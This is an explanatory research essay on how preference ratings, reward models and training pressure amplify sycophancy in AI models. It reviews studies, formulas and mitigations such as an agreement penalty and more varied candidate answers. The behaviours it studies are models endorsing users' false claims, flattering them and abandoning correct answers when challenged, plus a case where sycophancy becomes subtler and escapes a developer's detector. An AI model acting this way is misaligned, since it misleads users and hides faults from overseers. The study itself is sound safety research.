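Some developers have good reasons to remove conflicting preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format, and that clear, verified preferences improved results on every benchmark tested. It also acknowledges that some preferences are ill-defined or not universal. Benchmarks that count one answer in each pair as correct favour removing conflicting preferences because they give no credit for identifying pairs on which people disagree.

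*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses a separate reward model to find suspect labels, flagging pairs in which the rejected answer gets the higher score. This takes few resources and can catch accidental clicks, but it can also flag sincere choices, because the reward model's scores favor some kinds of answers over others.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels and treats the remaining variation as real disagreement. But it defines real disagreement as variation that leaves the basic order of preference intact. That definition covers raters who disagree about how much better an answer is, but not raters who sincerely prefer opposite answers.

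A more direct check would be to show raters the relevant facts and see who changes their choice. Developers could also ask separately whether each answer is accurate and which tone is better. An expert could then decide accuracy, even against a majority of raters, and the developer could keep the full range of opinion on tone.

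## How training enlarges a small bias in the ratings

If 60% of raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the finished assistant may agree more than 60% of the time. The reward model turns the ratings into scores, and the developer trains the assistant to write answers that score well. If the developer optimizes hard for those scores, a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the assistant. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training amplifies a bias toward agreeing with false claims.

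### From scores to new answers

Training has two aims that conflict: raising the scores and keeping the assistant close to the base model. For any prompt, the best compromise is

new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The formula multiplies each answer's base probability by a weight, exp(β × score), then scales the results so they add up to 1. When the training pressure, β, is 0, the assistant behaves exactly like the base model. A developer raises β by reducing the penalty for departing from the base model.

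Suppose the base model gives only two answers to the antibiotics prompt, one that agrees and one that corrects, each half the time. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, the score gap is 0.41. At β = 1, the agreeing answer gets 1.5 times the weight of the correction, so the assistant agrees 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. At β = 5, it gets 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times the weight, and the assistant agrees 88% of the time.

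#### Changing the makeup of the pool

Now suppose the pool contains "agreers", who pick the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and "correctors", who pick it 40% of the time. The table shows how often the assistant agrees after training, starting from the same base model.

| Agreers in the pool | Pool picks the agreeing answer | Score gap | Assistant agrees, β = 1 | Assistant agrees, β = 5 | Assistant agrees, β = 10 |
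|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | −0.16 | 46% | 31% | 17% |
| One third | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 0.32 | 58% | 83% | 96% |

The first and last pools differ by only 12 percentage points in how often they choose agreement, but at β = 5 the assistants differ by 52 points. The direction of the change flips when agreers pass one third of the pool, and small changes in recruitment have a large effect near that point. Raising the agreers' share from 30% to 40% would raise the assistant's agreement rate from 45% to 60%.

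Majority voting would add to the effect. If the developer with 60% agreers first took the majority vote of three raters on each item, then at β = 5 the assistant would agree 92% of the time instead of 83%.

The example assumes that there are only two possible answers, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, that the reward model fits the pool's choices perfectly, and that training reaches the exact compromise in the formula. It shows how a pool's makeup could affect an assistant's behavior, but nobody has measured these numbers in a real assistant.

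### When agreement rises

A real model can write many agreeing answers and many corrections, some much better than others. For this case, Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in agreement = covariance(agreement, weight) / average weight

Agreement is 1 for an answer that endorses the user's claim and 0 for one that doesn't. The weight is exp(β × score), and the base model's probabilities determine how much each answer counts. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with the most weight. The same result can be written as

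change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of corrections) / average weight of all answers

where p is the base model's chance of agreeing. In the pool with 60% agreers, the weights at β = 5 are about 5.02 and 1, with an average of 3.01. The change is 0.25 × 4.02 / 3.01, or 0.33, which takes the assistant from 50% to 83%.

#### A confident base model

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base model agrees with a false claim half the time. If it agrees only 2% of the time, the same ratings and training raise this to 9%, an increase of seven points instead of 33. A base model that already agrees 95% of the time rises only to 99%. In all three cases, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about five.

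Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect almost disappears if the base model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes. But a model may be confident in an answer only until someone disputes it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to measure this in 13 versions of open models. They defined a model's firmness as the lead its own answer had over the wrong answer that the user would suggest.

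When the user's suggestion came before the question, models rarely gave up their firmest answers. When the user replied "I think the answer is X" after the model had answered, most of the post-trained models gave up firm answers nearly as readily as shaky ones. Every post-trained version of OLMo 2, including the one that goes into preference training, changed its answer on every question in the fifth where it had been firmest. So knowing the right answer doesn't guarantee a low p when the user objects.

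### Measuring the raters' bias

To connect the change in agreement to the raters, Shapira and colleagues define a measure of bias for each prompt:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability that raters prefer a given agreeing answer to a given correction. The average covers all such pairs, with more weight on answers the base model writes more often. B is positive when raters lean towards agreement and negative when they lean towards correction. In the two-answer example, B is the score gap, which is −0.16 for the pool with 20% agreers and 0.32 for the pool with 60%.

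If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices, B equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. Light training then makes the assistant agree with users more often when B is positive and less often when it is negative. Raters could reward agreement with users on both sides of a debate, such as supporters and opponents of a new tax, so balancing the opinions in the prompts wouldn't remove the bias.

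#### Why winning most comparisons isn't enough

Agreement can win most comparisons even when B is negative. Suppose that 90% of the agreeing answers mildly endorse taking antibiotics and beat a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% recklessly advise doubling the dose and win only 1% of the time. Overall, agreement wins 54% of comparisons. The log-odds are +0.41 for the mild answers and −4.60 for the reckless ones, so their weighted average, B, is about −0.09. The few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins, so very light training would make agreement slightly rarer.

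This exception disappears quickly as training pressure increases, so a developer can't rely much on raters who reject only the worst flattery. Once training has nearly eliminated the reckless answers, penalizing them can't reduce agreement much further, but the mild ones still outscore the correction. In this example, an assistant that starts out agreeing 50% of the time would agree 87% of the time at β = 5.

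Outstanding corrections can have the opposite effect. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, nine corrections in ten score 0, and the tenth, which is clear and kind, scores 3. Corrections average 0.3, so light training favours agreement, which rises from 50% to 55% at β = 0.5. At β = 5, agreement falls below 0.1% because the assistant has learned to write the excellent correction. The result of strong training depends more on the best answers of each kind than on the average ones. This reversal can't happen if the base model never writes a correction that raters like.

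B can also be misleading when no set of scores fits the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers and circular preferences in which B is +0.32, but the fitted reward model scores corrections 0.07 higher on average. They prove that a positive B still guarantees a reward for agreement if it is large enough compared with the reward model's error. Mixed rater pools make such errors more likely because, as the Borda result showed, a single score per answer can't reproduce every pattern of disagreement.

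### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often existing reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which a user either suggests an answer or challenges the one the assistant has just given. For each prompt they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human preferences, scored the answers.

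The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the scores favoured correction on the rest. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. Agreeing answers came out ahead slightly more often when the prompt challenged the assistant's answer than when it suggested an answer.

The 30–40% figure may be too high an estimate of how often reward models favour sycophancy. The two instructions probably changed the style of the answers as well as the verdict, and the researchers didn't control for length or for how positive the answers sounded. A reward model that scores encouraging prose higher would therefore appear to favour agreement. The prompts also include cases where agreeing isn't an error, such as a version in which the user suggests the *correct* answer and a published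 example that asks for the assistant's favourite colour.

#### Choosing the best of several answers

The researchers tested the direction of the effect with best-of-N selection. A model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. No further training takes place, but a larger N acts much like a larger β. An answer's probability is multiplied by

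N × u^(N − 1)

where u is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. With N = 16, an answer that outscores 95% of the others becomes about seven times as likely, while an answer of middling score almost never reaches the user.

The researchers sorted the prompts by whether the reward model had favoured agreement or correction, then applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the first group of prompts and fell on the second. This supports the predicted mechanism, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The result mainly shows that the reward model's preference for agreement or correction, measured on one model's answers, carries over to another's.

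They also found that one model was more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it. None of these experiments varied the raters, so they are better evidence that scores shape behaviour than that the makeup of the rater pool shapes scores.

### A penalty on agreement

A developer who can't remove the bias from the ratings could correct the scores. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false claim. They looked for the smallest change to normal training that stops the assistant from becoming more sycophantic than the base model. For each prompt it is

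λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

or zero if the result is negative. In the pool with 60% agreers, λ is 0.32, which exactly cancels the score gap and leaves the assistant at 50% agreement. In the pool with 20% agreers, λ is zero, because training already reduces agreement.

The penalty only prevents training from making the assistant endorse more false claims. If the base model endorses half of all false claims, the corrected assistant will still endorse half of them, and a developer who wants it to endorse fewer must choose a larger λ. Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers suggest one value for all prompts that contain false claims. They didn't train an assistant this way, but they cite 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N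 selection.

Detecting agreement is the hard part, because software has to recognise both that the user's claim is false and that the answer endorses it. Users also often imply a view without stating it. If the penalty also applied to agreement with true claims, the assistant would learn to dispute them.

A detector that misses subtle agreement can make sycophancy subtler instead of removing it. Suppose half of the base model's agreeing answers say outright that antibiotics will help, and the other half only imply it by explaining how to take them. If the detector catches only the outright ones, then with 60% agreers, β = 5 and a penalty of 0.32, the assistant still agrees 75% of the time, and about five-sixths of that agreement is implied. A developer who used the same detector to check the result would see outright agreement fall from 25% to 12% of answers and might think the problem was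 solved.

### Personality before and after training

The formula applies to any trait that raters reward, including warmth. In 2022, Perez and colleagues ran early tests for such shifts by comparing models before and after post-training. According to Yao and colleagues, the large models in these tests already agreed with users' stated opinions after pretraining, and reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased this agreement nor removed it.

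*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) reports clearer changes in how models describe themselves than earlier work did. It compares six open models' answers to personality questionnaires before and after post-training. After post-training, the models described themselves as more agreeable, more open to experience and less neurotic, while extraversion and conscientiousness didn't change significantly. The paper puts the rise in agreeableness at about half a standard deviation. That number comes from a regression that used the trait scores to predict whether a model had been post-trained, so it is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

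*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) similarly reports that agreeableness and two caring values, benevolence and universalism, rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on the questionnaire's scale. These shifts didn't consistently match a second measure of the models' values.

Self-descriptions are also weak evidence of deference. When Han and colleagues instructed models to take on an agreeable personality, the models' agreeableness scores rose sharply, but their tendency to adopt a user's view on moral dilemmas barely changed. Both studies compare models before and after all of post-training, so their results can't distinguish the raters' influence from that of the example conversations the models imitated earlier.

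### Agreement before and after preference training

Some open models come with a saved copy from each training stage, which lets researchers isolate the step that uses preference data. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They measured whether the model abandons a correct answer under pressure, whether it sides with the user's opinions, and whether it validates users and accepts their framing when giving personal advice. The table gives the sycophancy score just before and just after preference training.

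| Model | Abandons correct answers | Sides with opinions | Validates in personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. This is strong evidence against the idea that preference training always makes models much more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because language models did the judging or supplied the ranking for the preference data behind OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

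Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved copies of open models from 30 lineages, each a training path from a base model to a finished one. They wrote a moral verdict into the assistant's first answer, had the user push back, and measured how much more often the model changed its verdict than after a neutral remark. In most lineages, the model already yielded to pushback before post-training. Between the base model and the finished one, that difference typically rose or fell by 11 percentage points. The measure counts any change of verdict, so some of the changes corrected a wrong answer.

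#### Averages can hide the effect

The average rate of agreement can change little even when the rates on individual prompts change a lot. Suppose that on 35% of prompts the ratings favour agreement as strongly as the pool with 60% agreers does, and on the rest they favour correction as strongly as the pool with 20% agreers does. At β = 5, agreement rises from 50% to 83% on the first group of prompts and falls from 50% to 31% on the second. The overall rate only falls from 50% to 49%, so a test that reported only this average would show almost no effect.

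Huang and Cai found a similar pattern in individual questions. Models that started from the same base but had different post-training yielded on different questions, even when they yielded about equally often overall. For Tülu 3 8B, the copy saved after preference training predicted which questions the finished model would yield on far better than another model built on the same base did. Huang and Cai didn't test whether reward scores explain the pattern, and the two models had also imitated different examples, but the results are a good reason to report sycophancy by type of prompt.

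#### Sycophancy from neutral-looking preferences

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) poses the most serious challenge to the analysis. The researchers challenged OLMo 3's correct answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with phrases such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

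The preference data didn't favor agreement. An AI judge found that 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user's view. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time, or log-odds of about −2.1. By Shapira and colleagues' account, a bias that negative should have made the model less sycophantic.

Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In half of the dataset, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 on that half alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were the chosen ones, it gave in 0.6% of the time. Fifteen training runs with other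 pairs of models showed the same tendency. The more sycophantic the writer of the chosen answers was compared with the writer of the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the trained model became.

The mathematical analysis doesn't capture this because it treats every prompt separately and assumes the raters' preferences on it are known. Only 4% of the conversations in the OLMo 3 data had more than one turn, and hardly any contained a user correcting a fact. So the model had to generalise from ordinary prompts to users' challenges, and it apparently picked up other habits of the model whose answers won. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs didn't help, which suggests the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

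The two studies of OLMo 3 found effects of very different sizes from the same training step. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the share of correct answers the model abandoned rose by only 3.3 points, from a much higher starting level. The higher starting level doesn't explain the gap, since the odds of giving in grew by a factor of 1.15 in their tests and about 3.5 in those by Blank and colleagues. The tests themselves differed. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions and escalated their challenges to arguments with citations, while Blank and colleagues used short challenges, most of which gave no reason.

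Human raters might pass on sycophancy in the same indirect way. If they choose a stronger model's answers because these are clearer and better informed, and that model also gives in more easily, the assistant could learn to give in even though no rater rewarded giving in. Nobody has tested this with human choices. Blank and colleagues recommend drawing the chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, which a developer could do without replacing any raters.

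## What the rater pool does not control

A rater who wants the assistant to correct the antibiotics plan can't choose a correction if both candidate answers endorse the plan. The base model also has tendencies before anyone rates its answers, and some survive training. Both facts limit how much changing the raters can change an assistant.

### The answers raters can choose from

Suppose the base model endorses the antibiotics plan 95% of the time. If the developer draws two answers at random, only about one pair in ten will contain an endorsement and a correction. In nearly all the others, a rater has to choose between two endorsements, whether that rater is a nurse or someone who believes in the plan. The reward model can learn from these votes which endorsement is better written, but not whether to endorse the plan.

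The Community Alignment paper, by Zhang and colleagues at Meta, gives the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model rarely writes faith-based replies, the dataset can't record who wanted them, however carefully the developer recruited the raters.

The team surveyed 15,000 people in five countries to see how well models' answers cover what people want. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Most tested one of two value dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and established beliefs, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and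 physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. If a prompt asked about a career change, a survival-oriented answer might focus on steady income, while a self-expression answer might focus on fulfilling work.

Each person saw 20 prompts and chose among four answers: one from each end of a dimension, a balanced one, and the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Their averaged choices gave them a score on both dimensions. In all five countries, people's scores clustered around the middle but varied widely. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts, and an AI judge placed the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly every model scored toward the secular-rational and self-expression ends. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range, meaning at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions.

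The other 59% may still have liked the models' answers, because the main analysis left out every case where someone picked the default Llama answer, the survey's best example of what models usually write. Each person's scores were also based on only about 14 choices across the two dimensions, so some of the variation between people is chance. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival-oriented answers.

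Raters usually see no more than four answers at once. When the researchers drew sets of four from the models, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one. Averages elsewhere in the paper imply 85% for traditional answers and 70% for survival-oriented ones. If 85% of sets lack a traditional answer and the chance of getting one is the same for every prompt, a model writes one about 4% of the time. A developer would then need about 23 answers for a 60% chance of including one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, didn't reliably help, because answers can vary in wording without varying in values.

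*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports similar uniformity among more than 70 models tested on open-ended requests from real users. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that some of the evidence compares answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which makes any two answers to the same question look alike. They still found some leftover similarity, and they don't settle whether the wider claim is true. Their objection weakens the Meta survey less, because the survey compared each model's answer with a balanced answer to the same prompt.

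#### Asking for four different answers

Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model can then make each answer different from the ones before it. The average share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction names neither value. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increased the variety they measured.

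The Meta team then tested whether this variety helped models learn. An AI judge stood in for the raters and always preferred whichever answer was closer to one chosen value, such as tradition. The prompts came from PRISM. Only the source of the candidate answers changed:

| Source of the candidate answers | How often the fine-tuned model beat its original version on the chosen value |
|---|---|
| Llama, sampled repeatedly | About half the time |
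| The 21 models in the original PRISM data | About half the time |
| Llama, asked for four different answers | About 70% to 90% of the time |

The judge's preference was the same in every row, but it barely affected the model when the candidate answers were too alike. One model asked to vary its answers was more useful than twenty-one models sampled in the ordinary way. Variety helped even with the secular-rational and self-expression values that models already favour, because a preference for secular answers can appear in the data only if the judge has other answers to reject.

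A real rater pool would probably have a weaker effect than this judge, which consistently favored one value. The same judge also graded the results. The experiment therefore shows that a preference can shape the assistant when the candidates vary, but it doesn't measure how satisfied people would be with the finished assistant.

A developer also has to decide how the answers shown to raters should differ, because answers that differ in values may not differ in warmth or deference. Community Alignment showed raters three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary Llama answer to each opening prompt, which may partly explain why agreeable answers had such a small lead in that dataset. To study deference, a developer could ask for an endorsement, a gentle correction, a blunt correction and a reply that asks for more information. There is some risk that the varied answers will be caricatures.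 If a model writes a clumsy religious reply, religious raters may reject it, and the dataset will record that they dislike religious replies.

*Value Drifts* (2025) examined Anthropic's early data and UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI ratings. The chosen and rejected answers mostly differed in length, tone or writing style, and only slightly in stance. The paper suggests this is why preference training did little to change the values of the models it studied. Raters may therefore have more control over how an assistant talks than over the positions it takes. Deference involves both, because a correction changes the verdict as well as the tone.

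### What reward models inherit

A reward model usually begins as a language model, so it starts with that model's associations. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how long these associations last. They gave ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score a long list of possible one-word answers. They sorted the words with a dictionary that psychologists use to study agency (concern with individual goals) and communion (concern with relationships).

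Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words such as "success" higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma group ranked communion words such as "love" and "friends" higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the *worst* thing ever. Both groups averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words, with five and none for the Gemma group and 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama group.

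These reward models came from several developers, so the researchers also trained their own on small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start. In a run with 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed early and then stayed roughly constant for the last two-thirds of training. More data reduced the gap, and the researchers estimate that overcoming it takes about 100,000 comparisons for these two models, while PRISM has about 27,000.

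A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen scored communion even higher than the one built on Gemma, and training on about 100,000 comparisons didn't close its gap with either of the others. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's training method protects the base model's language abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

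The researchers found the same difference in the original Llama and Gemma models, including the versions that had only been pretrained. An assistant can therefore inherit a base model's leanings twice if the developer also builds the reward model on that base. Suppose no rater compares a consoling reply with a practical one for a user who has lost a job. One base model writes the consoling reply 60% of the time, and the reward model built on it scores that reply 0.2 points higher. At a training pressure of β = 5, the assistant will console 80% of the time. If another base model has the opposite leanings, its assistant will console 20% of the time, even though the developer used the same ratings for both.

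#### What a one-word test can show

Scoring single words lets researchers test a model's whole vocabulary instead of a sample of answers, and it keeps length and layout from affecting the result. The test gives good evidence that two reward models can learn from the same ratings and still reward different things.

A reward model's preference between single words is limited evidence of how an assistant will treat its users. A model that prefers "love" to "freedom" might still score an honest review of a bad poem above a flattering one. In an answer of several hundred words, accuracy, length and structure also affect the score and could outweigh the word preference. Christian and colleagues note that earlier work found similar patterns in slightly longer answers, including some of nine tokens (words or parts of words), but that is still only a short sentence. They expect differences between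 reward models to affect finished assistants, but they didn't train any. Researchers could test this by training two copies of one assistant, each with a different reward model, and comparing their replies to people who are grieving or mistaken.

#### A test with a bad cake

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, came closer to testing behaviour. In one of their scenes, someone bakes a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The expert privately gives it between one and five stars. The language model then picks what the expert would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The researchers explained its choices with a formula from research on human politeness:

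value of a phrase = a × information + b × kindness + c × impression

Information is how well the listener could guess the number of stars. Kindness is how good the phrase makes the cake sound. Impression is how clearly the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be known for. The weights a, b and c show how much each goal affects the model's choices.

The team trained every combination of two base models (Qwen and Llama), two datasets (UltraFeedback and Anthropic's early data) and two training methods. With either dataset, Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did. The datasets also had an effect, with Anthropic's data leading to more weight on kindness and UltraFeedback to more weight on information.

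The experiment may understate the influence of the datasets. In half the runs, the scores came from a single reward model that had already been trained on parts of both datasets. Both base models had also gone through their developers' post-training, so some of the difference between them may come from earlier raters. A base model may reflect human ratings even if its current developer hasn't collected any.

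#### Habits from example conversations

Before preference training, developers usually have the model imitate example conversations. Yang and colleagues also measured sycophancy before and after this step. In their three models, imitation raised a combined measure of validating users, avoiding direct guidance and accepting users' assumptions by 27 to 35 percentage points, but lowered the rate at which the models abandoned correct answers by 8 to 18 points. Preference training then changed these figures by less than six points.

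The comparison is rough, because models that had only been pretrained needed a different prompt format and sometimes wrote incoherent replies, which the researchers excluded. Still, the combined measure rises so much that the example conversations are the first place to look for the source of this kind of sycophancy, before the raters. People may have written those examples, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, but changing who *rates* the answers wouldn't change the examples.

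Some deference is already present before post-training. Yao and colleagues found that every pretrained model they tested moved further towards a claim from a professor than towards one from an unreliable source. Models rarely gave up an answer just because a user objected until they had been post-trained. Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models often abandoned correct answers, but the simulated users in that study went on to offer reasons and citations.

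### Whose opinions the models express

If raters influence a model, it might seem possible to identify them from its opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 multiple-choice survey questions. They scored how closely the probability a model gave each option matched the share of a group that chose it, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

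Models with only pretraining came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The differences were small. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.683 with conservatives, and 0.708 with the highest earners and 0.692 with the lowest. AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the models with only pretraining.

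Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's models resembled the InstructGPT raters, most of whom were young and had degrees. They warned against concluding that the raters had caused the lean, because OpenAI hadn't published who rated answers for the models it sold. Another reason for caution is that only 17% of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey were American, while the comparison groups were all American.

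*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) adapted the method to seven open reward models and got a different result. These models came closest to people in the American South with less formal education. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so the audit doesn't describe the latest reward models. The finding on education is also less secure than some others, because the models' rankings of education groups were much less similar (a correlation of 0.42) than their rankings of income groups (0.91).

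#### Why the audits may disagree

The conflicting results come partly from different kinds of model. Elle's reward models resemble the *pretrained* models in the 2023 study, which also came closest to people with low incomes. Reward models may keep some of the opinions they start with, as they do a preference for "love" or "freedom". The reward models' preference data also varied. Three of the models came from OpenAssistant, whose raters were volunteers, and at least two others came from projects that used AI feedback.

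The method could also have contributed. A language model gives each survey option a probability, but a reward model gives it a score, which Elle converted into a probability with the exponential function. The probabilities therefore depend on how far apart the scores are, not just on their order. Suppose a question has four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". In one group, 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of people choose them, and in another, 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% do.

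| Reward model's scores for the four answers | Match with the evenly divided group | Match with the group that mostly agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Both sets of scores rank the answers the same way, and a developer could make them equivalent in training by adjusting β. Yet each appears to represent a different group. If a reward model gives short survey answers similar scores, this method will match it with the most divided groups, whatever their opinions.

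OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had the opposite pattern, typically giving more than 99% of the probability to one option. To check whether this certainty explained its results, Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each group's most common answer in the same way. The model then closely matched the usual views of liberals and moderates, so its liberal lean wasn't just due to its certainty. A similar check on Elle's reward models would be useful.

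Other audits make it hard to infer who the raters were from a model's opinions. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that open reward models trained on human preferences leaned left, and that larger ones leaned further left. But reward models they trained on datasets about truthfulness tended to lean left too. So a political lean can appear even when raters haven't chosen between political opinions.

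In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested how often nine newer reward models agreed with the choices of PRISM's participants, rather than with survey opinions. Agreement differed most by religion, ethnicity and location. For one model built on Mistral, agreement was 14.9 percentage points higher with the best-matched religious group than with the worst-matched. For a second model with the same base but different preference data, the gap was 9.9 points. This suggests that preference data matters as well as the base, though it doesn't show whether the raters or the answers made the difference.

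Gaps in how much a reward model agrees with different groups can look larger than they are, because comparing the highest and lowest of many groups picks out small groups with unusual results. One reward model built on Qwen had a 10.1-point gap between religious groups that wasn't statistically significant. PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, so a reward model may agree less with one group because that group's members happened to compare more similar answers.

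In a separate test, Li and colleagues had a language model answer controversial questions as a member of each group. Reward models gave higher average scores to the answers it wrote as younger, non-religious and North American people. This looks closer to Santurkar and colleagues' result than to Elle's, but real members of these groups may answer differently.

### Isolating the pool's own effect

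Suppose one developer hires students to rate answers from Gemma, and another hires retired people to rate answers from Llama. If the first assistant turns out warmer, the students' ratings may be the reason. But Gemma may have produced warmer answers for them to rate, or its own leanings may have carried over through the reward model.

A fair test would give both pools the same prompts, candidate answers, instructions, pay and time. Researchers would collect equal numbers of ratings from each pool and combine them by the same rule. They would then train copies of one base model, using reward models that also started from identical copies. The shared starting point should include any earlier imitation or preference training. The experiment by Ali and colleagues met several of these conditions, but its groups rated partly different answers.

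The candidate answers also have to differ in the quality being studied. If every answer endorses the user's mistake, students and retired people will produce equally deferential assistants, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that the pool doesn't matter. Repeating the test with both narrow and varied sets of answers would show how much more influence the pool has when the answers vary. Repeating it on a second base model would show whether the difference between the pools is specific to one model.

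Community Alignment could support a first attempt, because at least ten people rated the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers could group those raters by age or country and train one copy of a model on each group's choices. They would have about 26,000 choices to split between the groups, far fewer than the 100,000 comparisons needed to make Llama and Gemma converge. With so little data, a difference between base models could easily hide a difference between raters.

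## Ways to give minority judgments weight, and their costs

A developer can recruit varied raters, show them varied answers and keep every vote, yet still train an assistant that does not reflect the preferences of a third of them. Researchers have proposed many alternative methods, but most remain experimental. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that developers had not yet applied such methods to widely available models.

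### Scores that show disagreement

The smallest change is to have the reward model estimate how much raters disagree about an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that ordinary training follows the Borda count, designed a method for this called distributional preference learning. It uses the same preference data as before and needs no information about the raters. Each answer gets a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the simpler version, the range for answer A is a bell curve with mean μA and standard deviation σA, and

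P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Training finds the means and standard deviations that best fit the raters' choices.

Estimating how much raters disagree about an answer requires comparing it with many others, because a 60/40 vote on a single pair fits both a small gap in mean score with little disagreement and a large gap with a lot. Suppose a middling answer is compared with an excellent one, whose mean is two points higher, and a terrible one, whose mean is two points lower. If all three have a standard deviation of 0.5, the middling answer almost always loses to the excellent one and beats the terrible one. If raters are instead deeply divided about the middling answer, giving it a standard deviation of 5, it beats the excellent one 35% of the time and loses to the terrible one equally often.

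The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's separate ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread of possible scores for each answer. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure shows that the method detected the mix of two standards, although the data had no labels identifying them.

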